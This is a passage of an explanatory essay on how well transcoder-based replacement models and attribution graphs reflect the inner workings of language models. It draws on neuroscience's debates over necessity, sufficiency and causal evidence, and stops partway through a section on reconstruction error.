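# How well interpretability replacement models reflect the original network, judged by neuroscience's standards of causal evidence

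## Replacement models and the graphs drawn from them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Engineers choose its architecture and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does, so nobody wrote down the method a finished model uses to add 36 and 59. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover such methods by examining the model's internals. Its usual product is a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a part of the model's computational graph, made up of some components, or some of the things they represent, and the flow of information between them.

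To find circuits, researchers often train a second, more legible network to imitate parts of the original and substitute it for those parts. They then diagram how the resulting hybrid, called a replacement model, reaches its answer. The diagram describes the hybrid, and whether the original network works the same way is a separate empirical question. Neuroscientists face a similar question when they propose that a group of cells produces a behaviour, and they have long tested such proposals by destroying, silencing or stimulating the cells.

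### Inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Both blocks read the running vector, compute something from it and add the result back in. With $h_{\ell}$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out normalization for the moment,

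$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

The residual stream at any layer is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks, so a component in layer 2 can directly affect one in layer 12. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

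Attention blocks carry information from one token position to another. Each block contains several heads. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, called its attention pattern, and uses them to copy over a transformed version of what those positions hold. The pattern depends nonlinearly on the text, but once it is given, the copying is linear. The model also rescales the stream before each block reads it. This step, called normalization, is also linear once the number it divides by is given.

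The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The outputs of $\sigma$ are the neurons. Each neuron has a direction in the stream that activates it and a direction that it writes.

Individual neurons make poor units for circuit diagrams because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection. The standard explanation is superposition, in which the model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. An early remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a short list of active "features", each ideally with a single meaning. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders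 Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why these features also make poor circuit diagrams. A feature is typically a blend of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing how a feature below an MLP drives a feature above it means going through all of those neurons. The link also holds only for the input on which it was measured. A researcher may find that a feature for Polish surnames excites a later feature on one sentence without learning whether English surnames would do the same on another.

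### Transcoders, per layer and across layers

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's answer was to bridge the MLP instead of passing through it. A transcoder is itself an MLP with one hidden layer, much wider than the original, that learns to produce the original's output from the original's input while keeping most of its units at zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}.$$

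Training a transcoder minimizes $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalizes errors in imitating the MLP, the second penalizes feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Each unit is a feature. Its row of $W_{enc}$ is the direction that activates it, and its column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction it writes to the output. A feature's contribution to a later one at the same position, through the residual stream, is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product is fixed after training, so only the activation changes with the prompt. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder.

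This design is a per-layer transcoder, because a feature writes only to the output of its own layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, working mostly at the AI company Anthropic, built the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, on which most of the later argument turns. Its features still read from a single layer. The activations at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),$$

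where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream and JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The writing side is different. Features from a layer and from every layer below it join in reconstructing that layer's MLP output $y^{\ell}$:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

The training loss again has two terms, both summed over all $L$ layers:

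$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2, \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

In the sparsity term, $N$ is the number of features per layer and $c$ is a constant. Because the tanh levels off, a strongly active feature is penalized hardly more than a moderately active one, and the penalty is close to a count of active features. Multiplying by the length of the feature's decoder vectors prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoders to match.

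The cross-layer design makes the graphs shorter. Models often keep amplifying the same information layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders need a new feature for it each time. On a prompt asking for the word that is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb, Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed them all into features at layer 1. However, a CLT has more parameters, because a model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices instead of $L$. For the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, that is 136 instead of 16, although Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, still trained such a CLT in 17 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors.

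CLTs also have a less visible drawback. In the original model, the MLP at layer 7 computes its output only from the residual stream at layer 7. In a CLT, a feature that read the stream at layer 2 can directly supply part of that output, regardless of what happens in the layers between. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the CLT a different causal structure from the original model and raises the risk of a wrong diagram.

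The case for abandoning neurons is also weaker than it looked in 2024. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as sparse-autoencoder features do. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public per-layer transcoders and found that many features are near-copies of single neurons, with encoder and decoder directions that closely match the neuron's input and output weights. In late layers these copies account for around half of all feature activity, and in some models much more. The remaining features appear to reproduce poorly. When they trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, each with about a million features, only some 22,000 features appeared in both. That is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting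 each neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

Transcoders separate some meanings that neurons run together. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found a transcoder feature that fired on the phrase itself for about three quarters of them, but found a single neuron that did so for almost none. Still, if a feature appears in one training run and vanishes in the next, it is doubtful that it corresponds to part of the original network, however clear its meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski's evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary, so it is unclear how far this problem extends to them.

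### From a prompt to a graph

The replacement model substitutes a transcoder reconstruction for every MLP and computes attention as usual. Small errors in one layer enter the next layer's input, so the next transcoder receives activity unlike its training data, and the errors compound. With the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. That match is too loose to explain a particular answer, so for a single prompt they build a local replacement model, which follows the original more closely.

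To build the replacement model, the researcher first runs the original on the chosen prompt and stores every attention pattern, normalization denominator and MLP output. Transcoders then replace the MLPs. At each layer and token position, the researcher subtracts the reconstruction from the stored output, $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, and adds the difference back as a constant. Finally, the researcher fixes the attention patterns and denominators at their stored values. *Circuit Tracing* uses this method with CLTs, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies it with per-layer transcoders to the open Qwen-3 models.

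Freezing those quantities removes every nonlinearity except the features' own thresholds. The path from one feature to the next then involves only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so one feature's contribution to another can be calculated exactly. But freezing them also means the graph cannot show why the attention heads attended where they did.

An attribution graph lays out those contributions for one prompt. It has four types of node: the input tokens, the active features, the errors $e^{\ell}$, and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. An edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

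$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight, the sum over all linear routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. These routes run directly through the residual stream or across positions through the frozen attention heads. Edges from tokens and errors are computed the same way, with the embedding or the error vector in place of the decoder vectors. The edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation, which JumpReLU compares with the threshold.

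Suppose a model completes "Paris is a city in" with "France", and three features are active. Feature A, in layer 1, responds to "Paris". Feature B, in layer 4, responds to French places. Feature C, in layer 9, promotes the word "France". There is one error node, in layer 2, and every feature has a threshold of 0.8.

| Edge | Source activation | Virtual weight | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| token "Paris" → A | – | – | 4.0 |
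| token "Paris" → B | – | – | 0.5 |
| A → B | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| error → B | – | – | 0.5 |
| A → C | 4.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| B → C | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| error → C | – | – | −0.5 |

Feature A receives an input of 4.0, which exceeds its threshold, so its activation is 4.0. Feature B receives 0.5 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 3.0, which is the activation used in its outgoing edge. Feature C receives 1.0 + 4.5 − 0.5 = 5.0.

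The table also yields predictions. If A is set to zero, B's input falls to 1.0, which is still above threshold. C then receives 1.5 from B and −0.5 from the error node, for a total of 1.0. Removing A therefore lowers C by four units, one through the direct edge and three through B. These predictions apply to the local replacement model, which holds the error node constant at its values from the undisturbed run. In the original network, whatever the transcoder missed in layer 2 might itself depend on "Paris", in which case it would change when A does.

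Real graphs are far bigger, with around a hundred active features per token position and up to millions of edges even for short prompts. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these rescaled edges, adding up the strength of every path, long or short, gives the influence of each node on each other node:

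$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

By default, pruning the graph keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that carry 98% of the remaining influence. This reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Both thresholds were chosen by hand.

Even a pruned graph can hold hundreds of nodes, so researchers usually group them into supernodes. In the main example of *Circuit Tracing*, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but the paper groups them into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for this answer. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that met their needs. The diagrams that readers see therefore depend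 on a good deal of human judgement.

### Agreement by construction

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model reproduces the original's internal activity and output exactly. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same construction to an image generator, and the outputs again match to within rounding error. Neither match is evidence that the replacement model reflects how the original network works.

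The local replacement model matches the original network's output even if its transcoder is poor. Each layer's output is $\hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell}$, where $e^{\ell}$ is defined as $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, so the sum is $y^{\ell}$ whatever the value of $\hat{y}^{\ell}$. Each layer therefore passes the correct residual stream to the next. A transcoder that output only zeros would produce the same match, but the error nodes would then contain the MLPs' entire output, and the graph would run from tokens and errors to logits with no features in between.

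*Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a single fact stored in a language model but kept using a CLT trained before the change. On prompts about that fact, a score that credits only complete paths of features from input to output fell by about 0.3 at the median. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for each node's inputs, fell by only about 0.06. The paper attributes the gap to the error nodes, which absorbed what the outdated CLT could no longer model. The exact match would have held after any edit. Error nodes are not always minor, either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in related circuits built from sparse autoencoders, removing the error nodes on the residual stream severely disrupts the model.

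Ameisen and colleagues say that exact agreement "does not guarantee" a shared mechanism, and they compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which fits a function near one point and departs from it further away. The comparison is, if anything, generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches both the value and the slope of the function at that point, while the added constants guarantee only the value. Suppose the original squares its input and the transcoder doubles it. At an input of 3, the original gives 9 and the transcoder gives 6, so an error term of 3 makes up the difference. The outputs now match, but the original's slope is 6 and the replacement's is 2. With the error term fixed, an input of 4 gives 16 in the original and 11 in the replacement.

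The Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, is the counterpart of the slope for a whole layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of MLPs and per-layer transcoders in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They measured a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means that the two matrices point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. The features that copy single neurons scored about 0.3 on their own, and the rest of the transcoder scored about 0.05.

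### Three different claims

Discussions of attribution graphs tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One is output agreement, meaning that the replacement model gives the same answers as the original. This is an empirical finding for the full replacement model, which has no error terms, but the algebra above guarantees it for the local one.

Another claim is completeness, which means that the features in the graph account for most of the computation and the error nodes for little. Draye and colleagues report completeness of about 0.95 for CLTs on two small open models. This score is informative because it could have been low, but it compares two parts of the same graph. Ameisen and colleagues group output agreement and completeness under "sufficiency", meaning that the graph suffices to explain the behaviour. Neuroscientists use the word to mean that activating certain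 cells is enough to produce the behaviour.

Most readers conclude from a diagram that the original network reaches its answer by the steps shown, which is the claim of mechanistic faithfulness. A replacement model can score well on the other two without being mechanistically faithful. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data might still have learned a different function, one that goes wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

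Output agreement can improve while completeness declines. In a joint replication by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers trained a set of transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The predictions did become closer, but the share of influence running through features fell slightly.

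Addition illustrates how a replacement model can reproduce a network's answers without reproducing its mechanism. Some researchers have presented evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for a particular pair of final digits, such as 6 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that transcoders can match a model on individual prompts and still break up the geometry of its representations. Both accounts give 95 for 36 + 59, so checking answers can't distinguish them. Changing something inside the model should, because damaging one table entry should spoil only the sums that use it, while distorting the helix should spoil sums generally.

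To test a mechanism, researchers have to change something in the original network and compare the result with the graph's prediction. It is harder to settle which changes are informative, how large a change can be before it creates behaviour of its own, what a successful prediction rules out, and what evidence would be enough to show that the original network, and not only its replacement, computes the answer this way.

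## What neuroscience asks of a causal claim about a circuit

Biologists have long encountered signals that accompany a process without driving it. Researchers studying the body's daily clock spent years on genes and proteins whose activity rose and fell over the day but only followed the clock, until Konopka and Benzer discovered the *per* genes at its core. Anderson and Sternberg (2019) tell this story in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* to explain why biologists want to disturb a system as well as record from it. A feature in a language model can also be active on a prompt without contributing to the answer.

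### Blocking and mimicking

*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes three kinds of evidence normally needed to claim that a process underlies a phenomenon. Correlation means that the process and the phenomenon occur together. Blockade means that interrupting the process disrupts the phenomenon. Mimicry means that artificially producing the process causes the phenomenon. Geneticists call blockade a loss-of-function experiment and mimicry a gain-of-function experiment, and neuroscientists have adopted both terms.

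Neuroscientists test necessity by blockade and sufficiency by mimicry. Under the conditions of the experiment, a group of cells is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when the researcher removes or silences the cells, and sufficient if activating them produces the behaviour without any other deliberate intervention. Interpretability researchers also call a component sufficient if the behaviour survives when only that component is left intact, a test that is rarely possible in a living brain.

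A group of cells can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, or necessary without being sufficient. If two groups can each produce the behaviour alone, activating either one produces it, but silencing only one has no effect. If the behaviour requires both groups, silencing either one stops it, but activating only one doesn't produce it.

Early researchers relied on lesions, which permanently destroy tissue. Drugs and cooling silence an area for minutes or hours. Optogenetics gives chosen cells a light-sensitive protein, so researchers can switch them on or off within milliseconds. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, credit such tools with shifting the emphasis of brain research towards causal experiments.

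Ramirez and colleagues used optogenetics to look for an engram, the physical trace that an experience leaves in the brain. They looked in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only about 2–6% of the main cells respond to any one place. Active neurons in their mice made a light-sensitive channel only when the mice's food lacked the drug doxycycline. The mice first explored a harmless box, A, while on the drug. The researchers then withdrew the drug and gave the mice foot shocks in another box, B, so that the cells active during the shocks made the channel. After restoring the drug, they returned the mice to box A and shone blue light into the dentate gyrus. The mice froze, a sign of fear, although they had never been shocked in box A.

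The causal claim depends largely on the comparison groups. Mice that visited the second box without shocks had about as many tagged cells, but light did not make them freeze, so activating an arbitrary group of that many cells is not enough. Mice whose tagged cells had a fluorescent marker but no light-sensitive channel did not freeze either, which counts against the light itself as the cause. In another group, the researchers tagged the cells that responded to box A and later gave the shocks in box B without tagging. These mice had a fear memory, but the light reactivated the cells for the harmless box, and the mice froze no more than before.

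### One region, opposite answers

The dentate gyrus also shows why neither property means much without the conditions under which it holds. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) brings together experiments on the region that appear to contradict one another.

| Cells disturbed | Effect of silencing | Effect of activating |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the dentate gyrus | Impairs forming memories but not retrieving them | Impairs both forming and retrieving memories |
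| A few per cent of cells, active during learning | Impairs both forming and retrieving memories | Triggers the memory |

Silencing a similar share of other active cells did not have this effect, so it mattered which cells were silenced as well as how many. Someone who knew only the results of lesioning the whole region would have concluded that the dentate gyrus plays no part in retrieval, and might never have tried to trigger a memory there.

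Denny and colleagues point to differences in how many cells the researchers disturbed, for how long and at what stage. They suggest asking under what conditions the region is necessary for retrieval, rather than whether it is. That is sensible, but adding conditions after the fact can reconcile almost any two results, so the conditions constrain a claim only if the researcher states them before the experiment.

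Memory researchers still use both tests. In *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, Colón, Famuyide and Eisch (2026) count a group of active cells as an engram only if inhibiting it impairs the memory and reactivating it induces recall.

Even when a group passes both tests, different members may be responsible for each result. Anderson and Sternberg give the example of a single pair of neurons that controls feeding in fruit flies. One could argue that activating one of the two is enough to start feeding, while stopping it requires silencing both. Anderson and Sternberg recommend calling such cells necessary and sufficient "as a population". The same caution applies to the hand-assembled supernodes of an attribution graph. If disabling a supernode of six features removes an answer and activating it restores the answer, it doesn't follow that any one of the six does both.

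### The quarrel over the words

Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara argued in the *Journal of Neurogenetics* (2018) that most biologists who write "necessary and sufficient" misuse logic. In logic, P is sufficient for Q if Q holds whenever P does. Nature's editorial on their argument, *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018), uses the gene *eyeless* as an example. Flies need it to develop a retina, and biologists often call it sufficient as well, but developing a retina also requires other genes. The Yoshiharas prefer "indispensable and inducing". They also say that activating a single neuron may be enough to trigger an effect but not to carry out all of it (quoted in Neurocritic, *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*, 2018).

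The Yoshiharas also think that requiring strict necessity and sufficiency leads researchers to overlook important cells. Neuroscientists define a command neuron as one that is necessary and sufficient to start a behaviour. The Yoshiharas count only three cells that qualify, one each in the lobster, the sea slug *Aplysia* and the fruit fly. The Mauthner cell, which drives a fast escape reflex in fish and amphibians, does not qualify.

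Anderson and Sternberg reply that the words are shorthand for the results of two experiments and that no biologist takes them to mean more. Biologists who call a gene sufficient don't expect it to work by itself in a test tube. Anderson and Sternberg seem right about the vocabulary, since "inducing" needs its conditions stated just as much as "sufficient" does.

But researchers often don't know the conditions. Grace Lindsay's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited...*, in The Transmitter, points out that a behaviour depends on many circumstances that are sufficient only together. When activating area X produces behaviour Y, the researcher has usually not measured the state of the circuits in between, and chemicals called neuromodulators can drastically change how those circuits respond, so a slightly different experiment may give a different result. Researchers who work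 on language models are better placed because they can specify the prompt, the feature, the value they set it to and everything they held fixed, and anyone with the same model can repeat the test.

### Necessary parts that do not do the work

A more serious difficulty is that a part can be necessary for a function without performing it. Bassett and Bertolero (2019), in *On the nature of explanations offered by network science*, illustrate this with a dirt bike. If the chain breaks, the rear wheel stops, but it also stops without the engine or the throttle. A mechanic would be wrong to infer from the broken chain that chains generate force. Similarly, a brain region whose destruction abolishes an ability may only supply input to the region that performs the computation. Bassett and Bertolero therefore want measurements of the whole system and evidence of correlation as well as necessity, such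 as evidence that the chain's speed tracks the wheel's.

Anderson and Sternberg draw a related distinction between permissive and instructive parts. Fuel is permissive because a car won't run without it but goes no faster on a full tank than on a half-full one. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. Removing either one stops the car, so only a gain-of-function experiment can tell them apart. Suppose a language model contains a feature that marks a text as English. Disabling it might stop the model from completing "Paris is a city in" with "France", perhaps because the model switches to the Spanish or German name. The feature would then be necessary for the answer without helping to match cities to countries.

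Finding an instructive part does not explain the mechanism, just as a person can drive a car without knowing how its engine works. Neuroscientists routinely call a circuit necessary if inhibiting it makes a behaviour fail, and sufficient if activating it makes the behaviour appear. Having shown both, they conclude that the circuit causes the behaviour and more or less explains it. *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* (Gomez-Marin, 2017) objects that the activation experiment shows only that activating the circuit was enough *for the experimenter* to produce the behaviour, while the animal supplied everything else needed. It adds that the finding usually holds for averages over trials and animals, and shows whether the behaviour occurs but little about its structure, so "to intervene is not to explain". *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar, Gomez-Marin and colleagues, 2017)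 argues that taking behaviour apart carefully, in theory and experiment, is as important as manipulating neurons.

Anderson and Sternberg defend the tests against this criticism too, but call them "a critical first step, not a solution". The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Gomez-Marin grants that manipulation has value, and Anderson and Sternberg do not claim that it completes an explanation. The dispute is over how much of neuroscience should consist of such experiments.

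### What else a disturbance changes

Both tests assume that the researcher has changed the intended part and little else. Bernard (2020), in *Optogenetics*, explains how this assumption can fail when a researcher shines light on cell X and behaviour Y follows. Strong stimulation can leave a cell unable to fire, so the researcher silences a cell they believe they are activating. Inhibited cells can fire in a synchronized burst when the light goes off. The usual control, shining light on cells that lack the light-sensitive protein, shows that light alone does not produce the behaviour. Bernard points out that the behaviour might still require both the activated cells and some effect of the light on the tissue.

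Silencing methods that reliably cover the target area tend to spill into its neighbours, while more cautious ones may spare enough tissue to support the behaviour. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) describes an experiment on how animals locate sounds. The severe deficits that researchers often attribute to the loss of primary auditory cortex appeared only when the experimenters also silenced a neighbouring area.

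Silencing cells also changes activity in the rest of the brain. In one experiment that Denny and colleagues review, researchers silenced hippocampal cells that had been active in a place where mice received cocaine. Other cells that had been quiet became active, and the mice lost their preference for the place. Both the lost activity and the new activity contributed to the change in behaviour, so it would be incomplete to say that the silenced cells held the preference.

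Whether a deficit appears can depend on the task. Slonina and colleagues report that animals without a working auditory cortex have severe trouble telling rising tones from falling ones when both sweep through the same frequencies. When the ranges only partly overlap, the animals can tell the tones apart by their first and last frequencies, and they do almost as well as they did with a working cortex. Similarly, if a model can produce "France" by simple word association, disabling the features that look up a city's country may change nothing, even though the model relies on them for less familiar cities.

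### Lessons carried over to neural networks

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, including David Poeppel, a co-author of *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, apply these criticisms to AI. They complain that many interpretability studies treat locating a component that affects a behaviour as if it explained the behaviour. Researchers disable a component, or replace its activity with activity from a run on another input (activation patching), and see the output change, but they don't specify what the component does. Vilas and colleagues cite research on factual recall that located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model. Later work found that knowing where the information was did not mean that intervening there would edit it effectively.

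Their remedy is to explain a system at several levels at once: what it does and why, what algorithm it uses, and which parts carry out each step. Findings at one level then constrain the others. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits matter for speech, but they understood what each structure contributes only after someone had proposed the computational steps. For addition in language models, this approach would mean writing out the lookup table and the helix as algorithms before disabling anything, because a list of the features that addition depends on could fit either algorithm.

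*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out five principles for reasoning from findings to mechanisms, plus a preliminary principle about measurement, that any finding may depend on the method used to obtain it. The results of activation patching, for example, vary with how the researcher corrupts the input and scores the output. The paper also treats the choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis that needs testing. Transcoder features need this testing more than most units because they come from training the transcoder, not from the original model.

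Hu and colleagues then distinguish information that a network holds from information that it uses. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property off a network's internal activity. The probe can succeed even if the property has no influence on the output, and models do encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. Removing the information and checking for a change downstream addresses this problem, so the usual tests of necessity meet most of their requirements up to this point.

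The remaining principles require more than necessity and sufficiency, and one concerns a component's role. When researchers disable an attention head, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies across inputs, so the size of the effect reflects both the component and the system's reaction. Acute silencing in songbirds has a comparable complication. Hu and colleagues want researchers to name the operation that a component supposedly performs and use it to predict where a disturbance should have effects, which downstream quantities should change, and which should stay the same. Predictions of no change are particularly important because a crude disturbance that degrades everything will violate them.

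Hu and colleagues also want to know how the roles fit together. In mice preparing a movement, activity in a frontal area recovers after researchers briefly silence the half in one hemisphere, but it does not recover in the time available after they silence both halves. Researchers have to compare the two results to learn that one half can restore the other.

Hu and colleagues' last principle is to look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes. Individual features of sparse autoencoders can change between training runs while the subspaces they occupy remain reproducible. If the same is true of transcoders, the poor overlap Shabalin and Piotrowski found between two training runs may mean that single features are the wrong level of description, and that a diagram built from groups of features would be more stable. Hu and colleagues support their principles with earlier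 cases from both fields but no new experiment, so we don't yet know how often following them would overturn a published circuit.

### Seven requirements for an attribution graph

These experiments and objections suggest seven requirements for claiming that a feature, or group of features, does a particular job in the original model. None of the authors lists them in this form.

1. Correlation. The feature is active on inputs that call for the job and quiet on similar inputs that do not. This comes first because a feature can be necessary merely as background, like fuel in a car.
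2. Loss of function. Removing the feature's contribution from the original model damages the behaviour, on stated prompts and with a stated replacement value. If nothing happens, the feature may still matter, because something else may have taken over.
3. Gain of function within the natural range. Activating the feature produces the behaviour at strengths that the feature reaches on ordinary text. Anderson and Sternberg, citing Jazayeri and Afraz, mention the worry that disturbances alter a brain in unnatural ways. The neuroscientist Ölveczky, in Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, warns that such experiments may show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does.
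4. Controls for off-target effects. A disturbance of equal size to unrelated features, or in a random direction, does not have the same effect, and unrelated abilities survive. The mice that received no shocks served this purpose in the memory experiment.
5. Recording of intermediate steps. The features that the graph places between the disturbed one and the output change in the direction, and roughly by the amount, that the graph predicts. A change in the final answer alone is compatible with many routes.
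6. A prediction that separates rival accounts. The researcher names at least one other mechanism that would give the same answers and finds a disturbance to which the two would respond differently.
7. Agreement between independent methods. The conclusion survives a change of measuring tool. Two graphs drawn from the same transcoder do not count as independent, because they share whatever errors it learned.

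Several of these standards are far easier to meet in a language model than in a mouse. A researcher can read every neuron, run hundreds of control disturbances on the same prompt, and restore the network exactly after each one. Independent agreement is harder to obtain because features exist only in the transcoder. To check a graph without the transcoder, a researcher must first translate the claim into something the original model also has, such as its own neurons, attention heads or directions in the residual stream.

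## Matching the original model's outputs and activations

Researchers can compare a replacement model with the original without intervening on either one. They run both on the same text and score how closely the outputs, or the activations in each layer, match. These scores take little compute, but they depend heavily on which text the researchers choose and how they define a match.

### Agreement on the next token

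The 50% match that Ameisen and colleagues found for their 18-layer model comes from a hard test. They ran the full replacement model, with no error terms to correct it, using a CLT with 10 million features. From short passages in a public text collection, they kept only those on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to filter out "boring" tokens. Matching on 50% of these is a substantial resemblance, because a mistake in any layer can spoil a match and guessing among thousands of possible tokens would almost never produce one.

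The filter can affect the score as much as the transcoder does. Suppose a replacement model matches the original on 95% of easy tokens, such as the second half of a famous name, and on 50% of hard ones. It would score 86% on ordinary text in which four out of five tokens are easy. Keeping only correct predictions probably raises the score. Two competent language models will often agree on correct answers, so a match may reflect shared knowledge of English and not a shared method. Repeating the original's mistakes would be stronger evidence of a shared method, but this test excludes them.

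*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. It studies software that lets a language model store facts from one conversation and use them in another. For the smallest model, Qwen-3 with 0.6 billion parameters, the paper reports that the replacement and the original agreed on the top token 98.7% of the time. The study used 50 prompts for each of three tasks, so 98.7% amounts to 148 matches out of 150. The prompts for its circuits all stop at a fixed point in a structured reply, and in one task the next token can only begin one of four commands.

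It is also unclear what the 98.7% measures, because Mao and colleagues do not say whether they added the error terms back for this test. If they did, agreement is guaranteed however poor the transcoders are, and the two mismatches would be due to rounding. The other models in the study fit this reading. All four scored between 146 and 148 out of 150, although they differ in size and type of transcoder. Easy prompts could produce the same pattern. Mao and colleagues use the 98.7% to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found no circuits for extracting facts in the smallest model. That inference can hold only if the test left the error terms out.

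Image models need a different test because they have no next token. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that can classify pictures by comparing them with written labels. They replaced the MLPs over a range of layers and let each altered output feed the next layer. Classification accuracy held up mainly when they replaced only the later layers, or replaced every layer but only for the single token that represents the whole image. In some cases the replacement was more accurate than the original, which means it gave right answers where the original gave wrong ones. Those answers still count as mismatches, because a good stand-in has to agree with the original even where the original is wrong.

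Replacing only part of the network makes it easier still to match the original model. In its main case studies of the image generator FLUX.1, *DifFRACT* uses transcoders for 16 of the model's 57 blocks. When it tests a feature, it replaces only that feature's MLP with a transcoder. The rest of the network runs as usual and may correct some of the transcoder's errors before they reach the image.

### Reconstruction error

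Reconstruction error compares activity inside the network. A common version is the fraction of variance unexplained. For layer $\ell$ it is

$$\mathrm{FVU}^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^{\ell} - \bar{y}^{\ell}\|^2},$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the MLP's output, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ the transcoder's reconstruction and $\bar{y}^{\ell}$ the average output. Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than giving the average every time.

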